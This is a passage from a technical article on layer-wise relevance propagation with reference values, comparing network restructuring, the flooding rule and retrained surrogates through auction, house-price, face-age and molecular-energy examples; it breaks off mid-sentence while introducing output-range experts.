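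Starting the propagation from 1 instead of the network's output can also reverse the signs. If the seller hoped for 1,200, the network outputs −100, and LRP-γ should give the bidders −55 and −45. Starting from 1 gives them 0.55 and 0.45, which wrongly suggests that both bidders raised the price above 1,200. Multiplying the scores by the network's output fixes both problems because the rules are linear in the starting relevance, but turning off the setting is simpler.

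*Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula* (2020) uses the same convention when it adapts LRP to a regression problem. It starts from a relevance of 1, so its scores are fractions of the prediction, not amounts. An LRP tutorial from TU Berlin and the R package described in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) both start from the output itself. In PyTorch, a backward pass from a single output starts from 1 unless the user specifies another value, so the starting value is worth checking in Zennit as well.

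The other default to check is the treatment of biases. Julia-XAI's formulas for LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ all keep the bias in the divisor. With LRP-0 and the default starting relevance, the bidders in the rewritten auction network would therefore get relevances of 11 and 0, which are the old 1,100 and 0 divided by the new output of 100. These relevances don't add up to 1 or to 100, and the reference value affects only their scale. To leave the biases out, a user can define a custom rule whose modify_bias function returns zero.

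If a network has several outputs, the package explains the one with the highest activation unless the user selects another. This default is sensible for a classifier, where the highest score is the predicted class. But for a model that predicts a house's price and its age, it would explain whichever number was larger.

### Which networks qualify

Many image models already end with the required structure. The linear layer may also be an average-pooling layer, which averages activations over the positions in an image, or a combination of pooling and a linear layer. The face-age network was built to have this structure. It uses VGG-16, an image network trained on a large collection of photographs, to extract features, followed by a layer of 256 ReLU neurons and a linear output.

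Some regression models apply another function after the linear layer. A model of house prices might predict the logarithm of the price and then convert it to a price. Restructuring would then work on the logarithm, with log 1,000 as the reference value, so the shares would no longer be in dollars. For a price of 1,200, they would add up to log 1.2, or about 0.18. A share of 0.1 would mean that a feature multiplied the price by about 1.105.

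The network must also be rewritten for each output, because the reference activations depend on the output weights, and for each new reference value. With flooding, the reference activations also depend on the activations for the particular input, so each input needs its own rewriting. A network rewritten for one house would still output the right difference for a second, but its reference activations would be those calculated for the first. Only the biases of the copies change between rewritings, however, and Letzgus and colleagues report that restructuring runs as quickly as ordinary LRP.

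### What would have to change for transformers

A typical transformer ends in a normalization layer followed by a linear layer, with no ReLU layer between them. Step 1 still works because it needs only a linear output layer, but step 2 and the backward pass below it need more thought.

The three-neuron identity holds for any function ρ with ρ(u) − ρ(−u) = u. By this property, the first and third terms sum to z − ã, and the remaining term ρ(−z) equals ρ(z) − z, so the total is ρ(z) − ã. ReLU has the property, and so do GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions that many transformers use in its place. The hyperbolic tangent, common in older networks, lacks it. With GELU and SiLU, activations can be slightly negative and all three copies are generally active at once, so results for ReLU networks may not carry over.

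The normalization layer is a bigger problem. It rescales all its inputs together, then multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. One can subtract the reference activations from these biases, but a rule that includes biases will absorb the change in the bias terms and return the old explanation. Julia-XAI applies LRP-0, which is such a rule, to this second step by default. Its canonize function can split the layer in two, and a user could then assign a rule without biases to the part with the changed biases.

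LRP also needs rules for the transformer layers below the rewritten ones. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttnLRP* that the standard rules don't suit softmax, layer normalization, or the multiplication of one set of activations by another, and that earlier attempts to reuse them were numerically unstable or unfaithful to the model. They derive new rules from a linear approximation of each operation and test them on image transformers and on language models such as LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b. The method starts with relevance proportional to the model's output, so it has no reference value of its own.

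The two methods could be combined by restructuring the top layers and using AttnLRP below them. For a model without a regression output, it would be simplest to copy the face-age design by training a small network with one ReLU layer on top of the transformer. Restructuring would then work unchanged. The relevance sums would still need checking, because Achtibat and colleagues note that each linear approximation leaves a constant part and an approximation error. Both count as a bias, which can absorb relevance as it propagates down.

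For an existing transformer with a linear output, one could also try placing the reference activations in the last layer of GELU neurons, where coarse and fine effects may be easier to separate. The normalization layer lies between these neurons and the output, so one would have to fix its scale at the value for the current input, and the rewritten network would be exact only for that input. A transformer also adds each block's output to the block's input, so part of the prediction bypasses the GELU neurons, and the reference value would have to be divided between the two paths. There appears to be no published attempt at this. *XpertAI* uses trained surrogates to separate effects in the top layers and mentions formally equivalent networks only as a possibility.

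## Flooding: choosing which activations the reference absorbs

The reference activations must satisfy a single equation, Σⱼ ãⱼwⱼ = ỹ (or ỹ − b if the output has a bias b). The face-age network has 256 neurons in its last hidden layer, so the equation has 256 unknowns and infinitely many solutions. If the propagation rules leave out the biases, every solution gives shares with the correct sum, but the individual shares depend on which solution is chosen.

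In the auction, the hidden activations are 2,000, 200 and 0. For a reference value of 1,000, the reference activations must add up to 2,000. The table compares four solutions, all with LRP-γ (γ = 2.5) in the lower layer, LRP-0 in the upper layer and no biases in either layer. The correct shares are 100 and 0.

| Reference activations | Bids that would produce them | Relevance of sum and difference neurons | High bidder, low bidder |
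|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800, 200, 0 | 1,000 and 800 | 100, 0 | 55.0, 45.0 |
| 1,818, 182, 0 | 1,000 and 818 | 90.9, 9.1 | 61.9, 38.1 |
| 1,900, 100, 0 | 1,000 and 900 | 50, 50 | 92.8, 7.2 |
| 2,000, 0, 0 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0, 100 | 130.5, −30.5 |

All four pairs of bids would sell the item for 1,000, so the reference value alone doesn't determine which pair to use. The high bidder's share grows with the amount that passes through the difference neuron. It would be exactly 100 if that neuron carried 59.6 and the sum neuron 40.4, but we can only work out those amounts if we already know that the share should be 100.

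Reference inputs raise the same problem. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues note that a function of many variables has many reachable root points, but only a few are meaningful. A meaningful root point is close to the input and resembles real data. A network can behave in unintended ways at points even slightly unlike real data, which makes the explanation noisy.

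### Proportional reference activations reproduce scaling

The second row of the table has the same shares as scaling the finished explanation, and this is no accident. Its reference activations are the original ones multiplied by ỹ/y, which is 1,000/1,100 here. They satisfy the condition because

Σⱼ (ỹ/y) · aⱼwⱼ = (ỹ/y) · y = ỹ.

Neuron j is left with relevance aⱼwⱼ · (y − ỹ)/y, so every hidden neuron keeps the same fraction of its old relevance. If the rules in the lower layers leave out the biases, they divide this relevance in the same proportions as before, so input i receives Rᵢ · (y − ỹ)/y, which is the formula for scaling.

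Scaling is therefore one possible choice of ã, at least for reference values between zero and the prediction. Rewriting the layers does not by itself improve on scaling, even with a suitable propagation rule. An improvement requires removing more than the average fraction of activation from some neurons and less from others.

### The flooding rule

Letzgus and colleagues want the reference to absorb the coarse effects, which account for most of the output, so that the explanation can focus on the fine ones. They assume that the coarse effects are in the neurons with large activations. Their flooding rule applies one level t to all neurons and assigns to the reference whatever part of an activation exceeds it:

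ãⱼ = max(0, aⱼ − t), with t such that Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, aⱼ − t) = ỹ.

For t of at least zero, what remains of each activation is

aⱼ − ãⱼ = min(aⱼ, t).

A neuron below the level keeps its whole activation, and a neuron above it keeps only t.

With flooding, one can skip the restructuring, find t, give each hidden neuron a relevance of wⱼ · min(aⱼ, t), and run LRP on the original network from there. This works because only the first of the three ReLU copies that restructuring creates for each shifted neuron has any net effect. Where aⱼ is above t, the first copy has an activation of t and the other two are inactive. Where aⱼ is at or below t, the reference activation is zero, so the neuron needs no copies. The first copy has the same incoming weights as the original neuron, so any rule that leaves out the biases divides its relevance in the original proportions. This shortcut also works for LRP-γ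 and LRP-α1β0, whereas the shortcut for arbitrary reference activations works only for LRP-0 and LRP-ε.

In the auction, the level is 100, which gives the reference activations in the third row of the table. LRP-γ divides the sum neuron's relevance of 50 into 27.5 for the high bidder and 22.5 for the low bidder, and the difference neuron's 50 into 65.3 and −15.3. These add up to the totals of 92.8 for the high bidder and 7.2 for the low bidder.

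### How the flooded auction changes with the reference value

Letzgus and colleagues describe the auction only in words, saying that restructuring greatly reduces the influence of the sum neuron and preserves that of the difference neuron. The calculation for other reference values supports their description. Each cell with two bidders lists the high bidder first.

| Reference value | Level t | Relevance of sum and difference neurons | Flooding | Scaling | Shapley, clipped |
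|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1,000, 100 | 680.5, 419.5 | 680.5, 419.5 | 650, 450 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 500, 100 | 405.5, 194.5 | 371.2, 228.8 | 400, 200 |
| 900 | 200 | 100, 100 | 185.5, 14.5 | 123.7, 76.3 | 200, 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50, 50 | 92.8, 7.2 | 61.9, 38.1 | 100, 0 |

Up to a reference value of 900, flooding takes activation only from the sum neuron. Above 900, it takes equal amounts from both neurons, so the split between the bidders stays at 93–7.

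The bids that correspond to the reference activations show why this works so well. They are 500 and 500 for a reference value of 500, 900 and 900 for 900, and 1,000 and 900 for 1,000. In effect, flooding lowers the higher bid until it meets the lower one, then lowers both together. Attributing to each bidder their part of this descent gives exactly the clipped Shapley values: 400 for the high bidder and 200 for the low bidder at a reference value of 500, and everything for the high bidder at reference values of 900 and above.

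The flooded reference activations are thus as good as they could be in this network, and the error of 7.2 comes from the rule in the lower layer. The reference bids are 1,000 and 900, and only the high bid differs from its reference value. But LRP divides the sum neuron's relevance in proportion to the full bids, so the low bidder still gets 45% of it.

The bidders' shares depend heavily on the value of γ in the lower layer. They are 112.1 and −12.1 with γ = 1, and 81.5 and 18.5 with γ = 10. A γ of about 1.64 would give exactly the right shares. With γ = 0, the shares are 302.5 and −202.5, so good reference activations don't compensate for a rule that allows large positive and negative shares.

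### When a suitable level exists

The weighted sum Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, aⱼ − t) changes continuously with t. It equals the prediction at t = 0 and is zero once t exceeds the largest activation, so it reaches every reference value between zero and the prediction at some level t. If no output weight is negative, the sum never increases as t rises, and each reference value strictly between zero and the prediction has exactly one level.

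With an output bias, the guaranteed range runs from the bias to the prediction. The brain-age network had a bias of 57.32 years, so for a predicted age of 65, a reference value of 60 is within the range, but 40 is not. To reach 40, the reference activations would have to contribute −17.32 years, and whether any flooding level achieves this depends on the negative weights.

Negative weights can also produce more than one solution. Suppose two neurons have activations of 10 and 6 and output weights of 1 and −2, so the prediction is −2, and the reference value is 2. A level of 4 gives reference activations of 6 and 2, and so an output of 6 − 4 = 2. A level of 8 gives reference activations of 2 and 0, and so an output of 2 − 0 = 2. Both levels are valid, but the first gives the neurons relevances of 4 and −8, and the second gives them 8 and −12.

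In that example the prediction is below the reference value, but the same can happen above it. A third neuron with an activation of 3 and a weight of 3 raises the prediction to 7, and a reference value of 2 now has three solutions:

| Level t | Reference activations | Hidden relevances | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7.5, 3.5, 0.5 | 2.5, −5, 7.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6, 2, 0 | 4, −8, 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 2, 0, 0 | 8, −12, 9 | 5 |

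Letzgus and colleagues don't say which solution to use. The smallest level that is at least zero seems a sensible default, since it minimizes the positive and negative relevances that cancel each other. It isn't a complete remedy, because in this example a small drop in the reference value past 1 makes both this level and the first neuron's relevance jump from 3 to 9.

All the solutions are easy to find because the weighted sum is linear between neighbouring activation values. One can sort the activations, calculate the sum at each, and solve a linear equation wherever the sum crosses the reference value. A bisection search would return one solution without showing whether others exist. With bisection, it is therefore worth repeating the explanation for slightly different reference values to see whether it jumps.

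### Whether large activations are coarse effects

The auction network suits flooding because one neuron carries the whole average bid. Suppose 20 neurons replace that sum neuron, each with incoming weights of 1/20 and an output weight of ½. The network still computes the same price for every pair of bids, but the average bid is now spread over all 20 neurons. Each has an activation of 100, and together they contribute 1,000, as before.

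The difference neuron now has the largest activation, 200, although it still represents the fine effect. The level that satisfies the condition is 200/21, or about 9.5. Each of the 21 active neurons keeps that amount of activation and has a relevance of 4.76. The 20 neurons that share the average bid therefore carry 95.2 of the surplus, and the difference neuron carries only 4.8. The bidders get 58.6 and 41.4, a worse result than scaling gives.

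The decline is gradual. With the average bid in two neurons, flooding gives 80.2 and 19.8, and with five it gives 67.6 and 32.4. With ten, every active neuron has an activation of 200, so flooding removes the same fraction from each and gives the same result as scaling, which is 61.9 and 38.1 in all of these networks.

An activation can also change size without any splitting. Multiplying the difference neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its output weight by ten raises its activation to 2,000 but leaves its contribution at 100. Flooding then treats it like the sum neuron and again returns the result of scaling. Applying the level to the contributions aⱼwⱼ instead of the activations would avoid this, but splitting a neuron would still change the result.

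Large effects that oppose each other cause a different problem. Take two neurons with activations of 1,000 and 990 and output weights of 1 and −1. The prediction is 10, and the reference value is 5. Lowering both activations by the same amount leaves their difference at 10, so the flooding level t has to rise above 990 before the output changes. The output reaches 5 at t = 995, where the hidden relevances are 995 and −990, so almost all of both activations remains to be explained. Scaling gives relevances of 500 and −495, which is still poor but about half as large.

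The split auction network violates a property that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls implementation invariance. A method has this property if it always gives identical attributions for functionally equivalent networks, meaning those with equal outputs for all inputs. Gradients have it because of the chain rule. LRP lacks it because it uses ratios of finite differences, for which the chain rule fails in general. According to the paper, attributions from a method without this property may reflect unimportant aspects of a model.

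*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports an extreme case for LRP-α1β0, which it calls the z⁺ rule. The paper tests the rule on the image classifier VGG19, with some regions of the input disconnected from the output being explained. An added linear layer contains neurons that respond to these regions, but their contributions cancel in the next layer, so the output doesn't change. The z⁺ rule follows only the positive contributions, and nearly all of the relevance moves to the disconnected regions.

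Restructuring depends on the same weakness. The rewritten auction network computes the same function as the original network with its output bias lowered by 1,000, yet LRP gives 92.8 and 7.2 for the rewritten network and 680.5 and 419.5 for the other. A method with implementation invariance would give the same explanation for both, so rewriting the layers would not change it. Flooding can improve an explanation only because LRP depends on how a network represents a function, so a bad representation can also make the explanation worse.

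How real networks divide up their effects is an empirical question. Samek and colleagues describe neural representations as multiscale and distributed, with local and global effects combined in each prediction, which is a reason for caution. Letzgus and colleagues found that flooding had a larger advantage over scaling in networks with only 20 hidden neurons. They suggest that flooding would mistake a large component for many small ones if a network spread it over many neurons, which small networks can't do. They also speculate that adding neurons gradually during training might separate coarse effects from fine ones.

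For an existing network, one can plot each hidden neuron's activation against the output over many inputs. Letzgus and colleagues recommend such plots in *XpertAI* for choosing output ranges, but they would also help here. The activation of a neuron with a coarse effect should rise or fall across the whole range of outputs, while that of a neuron with a local effect should change mainly within part of it. If the neurons with the largest activations aren't the ones that change across the whole range, there is little reason to prefer flooding to scaling.

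### Predictions below the reference value

If the seller hoped for 1,200, the reference activations in the auction must add up to 2,400, which is more than the original 2,200. The flooding formula can still reach this total with a negative level of −66.7, which raises all three activations by 66.7, to 2,066.7, 266.7 and 66.7. No pair of bids could produce these values, because the second and third neurons compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, which can't both be positive.

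With γ = 2.5, the bidders get −44.0 and −56.0, so the low bidder gets more of the −100 total, as one might expect. Reference activations of 2,200, 200 and 0, which correspond to bids of 1,200 and 1,000, gave −55 and −45 under the same rule. Scaling gave −61.9 and −38.1. The clipped Shapley values don't cover this case, so there is no agreed standard for choosing among these answers. With γ = 0, flooding gives −385 and 285, which is clearly wrong because the second bid can't have raised the price by 285.

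A negative level doesn't always exist either. In the network with activations of 10 and 6 and weights of 1 and −2, no level of either sign can bring the weighted sum above 4, so a reference value of 5 is out of reach. For the face-age network, Letzgus and colleagues therefore changed the formula whenever the predicted age was below the reference value:

- Where wⱼ is positive, ãⱼ = aⱼ + t/4.
- Where wⱼ is zero or negative, ãⱼ = max(0, aⱼ − t).

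With t above zero, this raises the activations that increase the predicted age and lowers those that decrease it. Both changes increase the weighted sum, so it can only grow with t. If at least one weight is positive, the sum grows without limit, and every reference value above the prediction has exactly one solution. For the two-neuron network and a reference value of 2, t is 1.78 and the hidden relevances are −0.44 and −3.56. A reference value of 5 now has a solution too, at t = 3.11.

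The factor of 4 changes the explanation. Without it, the two relevances would be −1.33 and −2.67, so the first neuron would receive a third of the shortfall instead of a ninth. Letzgus and colleagues say that the asymmetry between positive and negative weights makes it possible to explore activation patterns associated with higher ages, but they don't justify the number 4 or test alternatives. The factor has no effect in the auction, where all the output weights are positive.

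The modified rule also changes what a hidden neuron's relevance means. Under ordinary flooding, a neuron's relevance has the sign of its output weight, so the hidden layer can contain both positive and negative evidence. Under the modified rule, no hidden neuron has positive relevance, and a neuron with a positive output weight gets −wⱼt/4 whether the image activated it strongly or not at all.

Giving relevance to an inactive neuron can make sense. If a neuron responds to wrinkles and a face has none, the neuron's inactivity is one reason the model doesn't predict an age of 80. LRP-ε without biases then gives negative relevance to whatever suppressed the neuron, such as smooth skin. But if the face has a few wrinkles and the neuron is active, the same rule gives negative relevance to the wrinkles, even though they raised the predicted age. This makes the sign of a single region's relevance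 hard to interpret.

### Faces explained against three ages

Letzgus and colleagues applied both versions of the rule to the face-age network. The data were about 20,000 photographs of faces with known ages, more of them young than old. Each photograph was 200 by 200 pixels, with the face aligned and centred. The researchers produced nine heatmaps, explaining the predictions for three people aged 1, 50 and 96 relative to reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years. If the predicted ages were close to the true ones, the three heatmaps for the baby and the one comparing the 50-year-old with the reference value of 80 used the modified rule.

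The heatmaps show positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue. They range from strongly red for the 96-year-old with a reference age of 10 to strongly blue for the baby with a reference age of 80. This pattern mainly confirms that the relevance values add up to about the right total, since a face that looks 86 years older than the reference must have a large positive total.

Within each row, the explanation changes with the reference value. When the 96-year-old was compared with 10, all the facial features contributed to the higher age. When the reference was 80, mainly the area around the eyes contributed. Scaling could not have produced this change, because it keeps the proportions fixed. The baby's face showed a similar pattern. The eyes were the main reason for its lower age compared with 10, and more distant reference values gave less detailed maps.

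Relative to a reference value of 40, the map of the 50-year-old's face had no strongly positive or negative regions. Letzgus and colleagues conclude that, according to the model, the person had no features that were particularly atypical for the age group. That may be so, but the map was likely to be pale in any case, because a difference of only about ten years was distributed over 40,000 pixels.

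The baby was wearing a hat, and the hat and hairline became more important as the reference value rose. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the model associated the hat with old age, possibly because it resembled white hair. The change in the heatmap may also come partly from the modified rule. A neuron with a negative weight can contribute no more than its whole activation to the shortfall, so as the reference value rises, more of the shortfall has to come from neurons with positive weights. Their relevance depends on t and their output weights, not on how strongly the picture activated them. Covering the hat and predicting the age again would have helped to decide between the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

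The researchers also trained a classifier to decide whether a person was older than 50. Its heatmaps showed evidence for or against being over 50, but couldn't distinguish a comparison with age 40 from one with age 80. This illustrates the advantage of a reference value, but it doesn't show that flooding chose the right reference activations. The paper interprets the flooding heatmaps qualitatively, using three selected people, and doesn't show heatmaps from scaling or another choice of ã alongside them.

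Later evidence supports the finding about the eyes. For *XpertAI*, Letzgus and colleagues used the same kind of network and data and selected people with a predicted age above 77. Replacing these people's eyes with those of the dataset's average face, which was younger, consistently lowered the predicted age. The model seems to rely on the eyes when it predicts a very old age. However, they designed this test to check heatmaps from a different method, so it doesn't confirm how many years flooding assigned to the eyes or any other part of the face.

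## Retraining the network on the shifted target

Letzgus and colleagues train a second network, a surrogate, to output the prediction minus the reference value, and then run ordinary LRP on the surrogate. For the house priced at 1,200, with a reference value of 1,000, the surrogate should output 200, which LRP then divides among the features. The training determines how the hidden neurons represent that difference. Unlike restructuring, retraining doesn't require choosing reference activations or having a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer at the top of the network.

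### The objective

Training adjusts the parameters θ of the surrogate ĝ to minimize

E(θ) = Σₙ (ĝ(xₙ; θ) − g(xₙ))² · 1[τ⁻ ≤ g(xₙ) ≤ τ⁺],

where g(xₙ) = f(xₙ) − ỹ. The last factor is 1 if the shifted output lies between τ⁻ and τ⁺, and 0 otherwise, so examples outside this band don't count. With a reference value of 1,000, τ⁻ = −300 and τ⁺ = 500, the only houses that count are those the original model prices between 700 and 1,500.

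A narrow band focuses training on small differences near the reference value but leaves fewer examples to learn from. Letzgus and colleagues advise narrowing it only as long as predictions for new data don't get worse. In their benchmark tests, they rescaled the training targets to between 0 and 1 and set τ⁻ to −0.3 and τ⁺ to infinity. This dropped examples far below the reference value and kept all those above it, which suited the tests because no explained prediction was below the reference value.

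The formula uses the original model's predictions as targets, so it needs inputs but no measured values. However, the guidelines in the same paper refer to adjusting the training targets, which would normally be measured values. The choice of targets matters when the original model is wrong. If it overprices a house by 150, the owner may want to know why, but a surrogate trained on actual sale prices may not reproduce the error, in which case it can't be used to explain it.

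### Keeping the surrogate close to the original

The easiest way to fit the shifted target is to lower the output bias by ỹ. This reduces the error to zero but, as in the auction, doesn't change the explanation. Letzgus and colleagues therefore freeze the output bias at its original value, or add a penalty to the objective, so that the layers below have to change. The brain-age network had a similar constraint if its output bias stayed at the mean age during training.

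As with restructuring, a non-zero output bias can leave part of the difference unexplained. Setting the bias to zero before freezing it would avoid this.

Even with the output bias frozen, retraining can shift the output through the bias of a hidden neuron. A spare hidden neuron with no incoming weights, a bias of 1,000 and an output weight of −1 would have the same effect as lowering the output bias by 1,000, and LRP would again leave the bidders' shares unchanged. A stricter option in the guidelines is to freeze all the weights and adjust only the biases of the hidden layers, but this can make the shifted target impossible to fit. All three output weights in the auction network are positive, so with an output bias of zero it could never output the −100 required for an item that sells at 900. Letzgus and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring whether the constraints still allow a good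 fit.

The other safeguards limit how far the surrogate drifts from the original model:

- **Original weights.** In the benchmark, training started from the weights of the original model. A random start could lead to a quite different solution that fits equally well.
- **Frozen lower layers.** The lower layers of an image network detect general features such as edges. Retraining only the layers above them preserves these features and reduces the cost.
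- **Original accuracy.** Training should continue until the error is about as low as the original model's, however many passes through the data this takes. An error of 20 is less than 2% of a price of 1,200, but it is 10% of the 200 to be explained.
- **Similar data.** The retraining data should have the same distribution as the original training data, or a similar one. Privacy rules, trade secrets or the sheer size of the dataset may rule this out.

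These safeguards are in tension with the purpose of retraining. The hidden layers have to change enough to separate fine effects from coarse ones, but the model's reasons for its predictions should stay the same. Letzgus and colleagues give no way to measure whether a surrogate meets both requirements. Each new reference value also needs its own surrogate, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

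### The same predictions for different reasons

Even a surrogate that fits its data perfectly can weight the features differently from the original model. The linear house model adds 8 per square metre, 100 per room and a constant 100. Suppose every house in the retraining data has exactly one room per 25 square metres. A surrogate that adds 12 per square metre, gives the number of rooms no weight and subtracts 900 then matches f(x) − 1,000 for every house in the data.

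The original model prices a house of 75 square metres and three rooms at 1,000, and one of 100 square metres and four rooms at 1,300. In the original model, 200 of the difference is due to size and 100 to the extra room, but the surrogate attributes all 300 to size. This mistake affects the output only for houses with a different ratio of size to rooms. For 100 square metres and three rooms, the surrogate outputs 300 instead of 200.

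Letzgus and colleagues warn that a surrogate trained on too limited a dataset may pick up a Clever Hans effect, relying on a cue that merely happens to accompany the right answer. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) They also warn that the surrogate may lose a Clever Hans effect that the original model had. For example, if a model raises its estimate whenever a photograph carries the logo of an expensive estate agency, a surrogate retrained on photographs without logos might stop doing so. The surrogate's explanations would then look sensible and hide the original model's flaw from an auditor.

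Studies of molecular models show that similar accuracy is weak evidence that two networks make their predictions for similar reasons. In *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of a network called PaiNN on a molecule of 42 atoms, the first with a function that smoothly reduced the influence of distant atoms and the second without it. Their typical errors in predicting forces were almost equal, at 0.163 kilocalories per mole per ångström for the first and 0.159 for the second. But in 30 simulations of the moving molecule with each network, 1 failed with the first and 24 failed with the second.

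Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, trained two network designs on simulations of water and found similar explanations for both. For methane, one design learned a few implausible attractions among groups of three molecules that the other did not, although both reproduced the structure of the liquid. Neither study retrained a network from its own weights. Such retraining should usually cause smaller changes than using a new design or training from scratch.

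Comparing gradients is a simple way to check the surrogate, though Letzgus and colleagues don't mention it. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a function's gradient, so a faithful surrogate should have the same gradient as the original model at every input. In the house example, the gradients are 8 and 100 for the original and 12 and 0 for the surrogate, which reveals the problem even where the two outputs agree. For a model that predicts a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms, the gradients give the forces on the atoms, so the check also compares the forces that the two models predict.

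### Molecular energies relative to single bonds

Letzgus and colleagues demonstrated retraining on SchNet, a graph neural network that predicts properties of molecules. In SchNet, each atom has a set of activations and repeatedly exchanges information with nearby atoms. The researchers trained it on QM9, a dataset of small molecules in their relaxed shapes, to predict the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. Chemists expect most of this energy to come from the bonds, and double bonds to contribute more than single ones. The researchers tested whether the explanations showed both patterns.

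For the explanations, they used GNN-LRP, an extension of LRP to graph neural networks. Ordinary LRP adds up everything that arrives at an atom before passing it further down. GNN-LRP keeps the contributions separate and records the route each one took:

Rⱼₖₗ… = (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖₗ….

Suppose an oxygen atom has a relevance of 10 in the top layer, of which 6 came from its own activations in the layer below and 4 from a neighbouring carbon atom. GNN-LRP stores the 6 under "oxygen, oxygen" and the 4 under "carbon, oxygen". After all the layers, each such sequence of atoms, called a walk, has its own score. If the rules conserve relevance, the walk scores add up to the predicted energy. One can also group the scores by atom and by bond.

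The first model had a reference value of zero and a mean absolute error of 0.017 electronvolts (eV). The researchers then retrained the network relative to the mean energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds, and the mean absolute error was 0.015 eV. The amount subtracted presumably grows with the size of the molecule. At 4 eV per atom, for example, a molecule of 20 atoms would have a reference value of 80 eV.

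For paracetamol, the zero reference put much of the relevance on the atoms, and the strengths of the bonds were hard to tell apart. After retraining, the double bond and the aromatic ring stood out, and the single bonds received little relevance. Averages over 100 randomly chosen QM9 molecules showed the same shift away from the atoms. In both models, the contribution of a bond increased with its order (single, double or triple), so the original model had also learned this pattern, but the atoms' large shares of the relevance made it hard to see in the explanations.

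Part of this improvement follows from the choice of reference. If the energy left to explain is roughly zero on average for molecules with only single bonds, most of the remaining energy in other molecules has to come from other kinds of bonds. The reference doesn't guarantee that LRP will assign this energy to the right bonds, but the paracetamol result suggests that LRP did.

Simply subtracting the mean energy per atom from each atom's relevance in the original explanation might also have worked. Subtracting equal amounts from every feature worked poorly in the auction, but it makes more sense when the reference is itself an amount per atom. Letzgus and colleagues don't report a comparison of the two methods. They also plot the average contributions in arbitrary units, so readers can't check how many electronvolts moved from the atoms to the bonds.

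### Stretching a carbon–oxygen bond

A second experiment used a molecule with the formula H₇C₅N₃O, with its carbon–oxygen bond stretched by 0.4 ångströms. A stretched molecule is less stable, so pulling it apart should take less energy. The original model predicted a decrease of 1.45 eV, and the retrained model predicted a decrease of 2.46 eV.

If the retrained model computed exactly f(x) − ỹ, the two changes would be equal, because stretching a bond doesn't alter the number of atoms and the reference value cancels. They differ by 1.01 eV, so the models are different functions, and an explanation of the retrained model isn't strictly an explanation of the original.

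This gap is much larger than one would expect from the test errors. If both errors were measured on the same molecules against the same true energies, the two models' predictions can differ by at most 0.017 + 0.015 = 0.032 eV on average. For the stretched molecule, the predicted changes differ by more than 30 times that amount. QM9 contains only relaxed molecules, so neither model was trained on a bond stretched like this. The paper gives no independently calculated energy for the stretched molecule, so it is unclear which model was closer to the truth.

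The relevance around the stretched bond fell sharply and even became negative in the retrained model's explanation, but it hardly changed visibly in the original model's. Letzgus and colleagues attribute the clearer picture to the better reference value. That is probably part of the reason, since a local change is easier to see once the atoms' large shares are gone. But the change to explain was also 70% larger for the retrained model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference value.

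Letzgus and colleagues justify using the retrained model by its comparable accuracy and its agreement with chemistry. This is reasonable for learning about molecules, because a chemist can use whichever accurate model is easier to interpret. The argument is weaker for checking the original model before relying on it, since the original might have a fault that a sensible explanation of the retrained model would not reveal. They prefer restructuring where the network allows it, and recommend retraining for networks with a different top structure or for users who don't want to alter a network's internals. The benchmark error of retraining was only slightly higher than that of restructuring.

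### Reference energies in later work

Later studies of molecular models have used GNN-LRP without retraining. Esders and colleagues explain the whole predicted energy, then divide the absolute value of each walk's relevance by the sum of all the absolute values. The resulting scores have no sign or unit and sum to 100%.

A reference energy would still change such shares. Suppose the atoms of a molecule have a relevance of 60, a double bond 30 and a single bond 10. If the reference energy removes 50 from the atoms and nothing from the bonds, the atoms' share falls from 60% to 20%, the double bond's rises from 30% to 60%, and the single bond's rises from 10% to 20%. Comparisons between bonds would stay the same, since the double bond remains three times as important as the single bond, but comparisons between bonds and atoms would change.

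Bonneau and colleagues study simplified models in which one bead stands for a whole molecule or amino acid. They don't assign an energy unit to the relevance scores because their networks use SiLU, for which their decomposition is only approximate and the scores don't add up exactly to the energy. They were less cautious in the preprint, *Peering inside the black box* (2024), where they described the summed scores as energy contributions.

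These networks also learned from forces alone. Adding a constant to the energy leaves the forces unchanged, so training doesn't fix the zero point of the predicted energy. Even an exact decomposition would therefore give shares of the total that have little physical meaning. For the protein NTL9, Bonneau and colleagues subtracted the folded protein's map of relevance scores from the maps of two partly folded states, and the normal protein's map from those of two mutants. In one mutant, a larger amino acid replaced the one at position 30, and the difference map showed that the entire helix around it had weakened.

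This subtraction needs no surrogate, and both maps come from the same model. One could also have subtracted the relaxed molecule's relevance scores from the stretched molecule's in the original SchNet model. With a conserving rule, the differences would add up to that model's predicted change of −1.45 eV, and the atoms' large shares would mostly cancel.

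## Splitting the prediction into output ranges

Restructuring and retraining must both be repeated for every reference value. In *XpertAI*, Letzgus and colleagues instead divide the prediction into pieces that each cover one interval of output values. Once a user has an explanation of every piece, they can add up some of these explanations to answer questions about many reference values.

### Pieces and queries

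All pieces have the same width τ, and piece m covers the outputs from mτ to (m + 1)τ:

zₘ = min(max(y − mτ, 0), τ), for m = 0, 1, 2, …

A piece is 0 if the prediction y is below its interval and τ, the interval's width, if y is above it. If y falls inside the interval, the piece is the distance from the interval's lower end to y. With y = 60 and τ = 10, the first six pieces are 10 each and all later ones are 0. With y = 57, the sixth piece would be 7. The pieces add up to y as long as y isn't negative, which can be ensured by adding a constant to the output.

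A range expert is an added output unit that produces one piece of the prediction. The name comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which several small networks specialise in different parts of a problem.

The user asks a question by choosing a weight wₘ for each piece. The weighted sum is the query:

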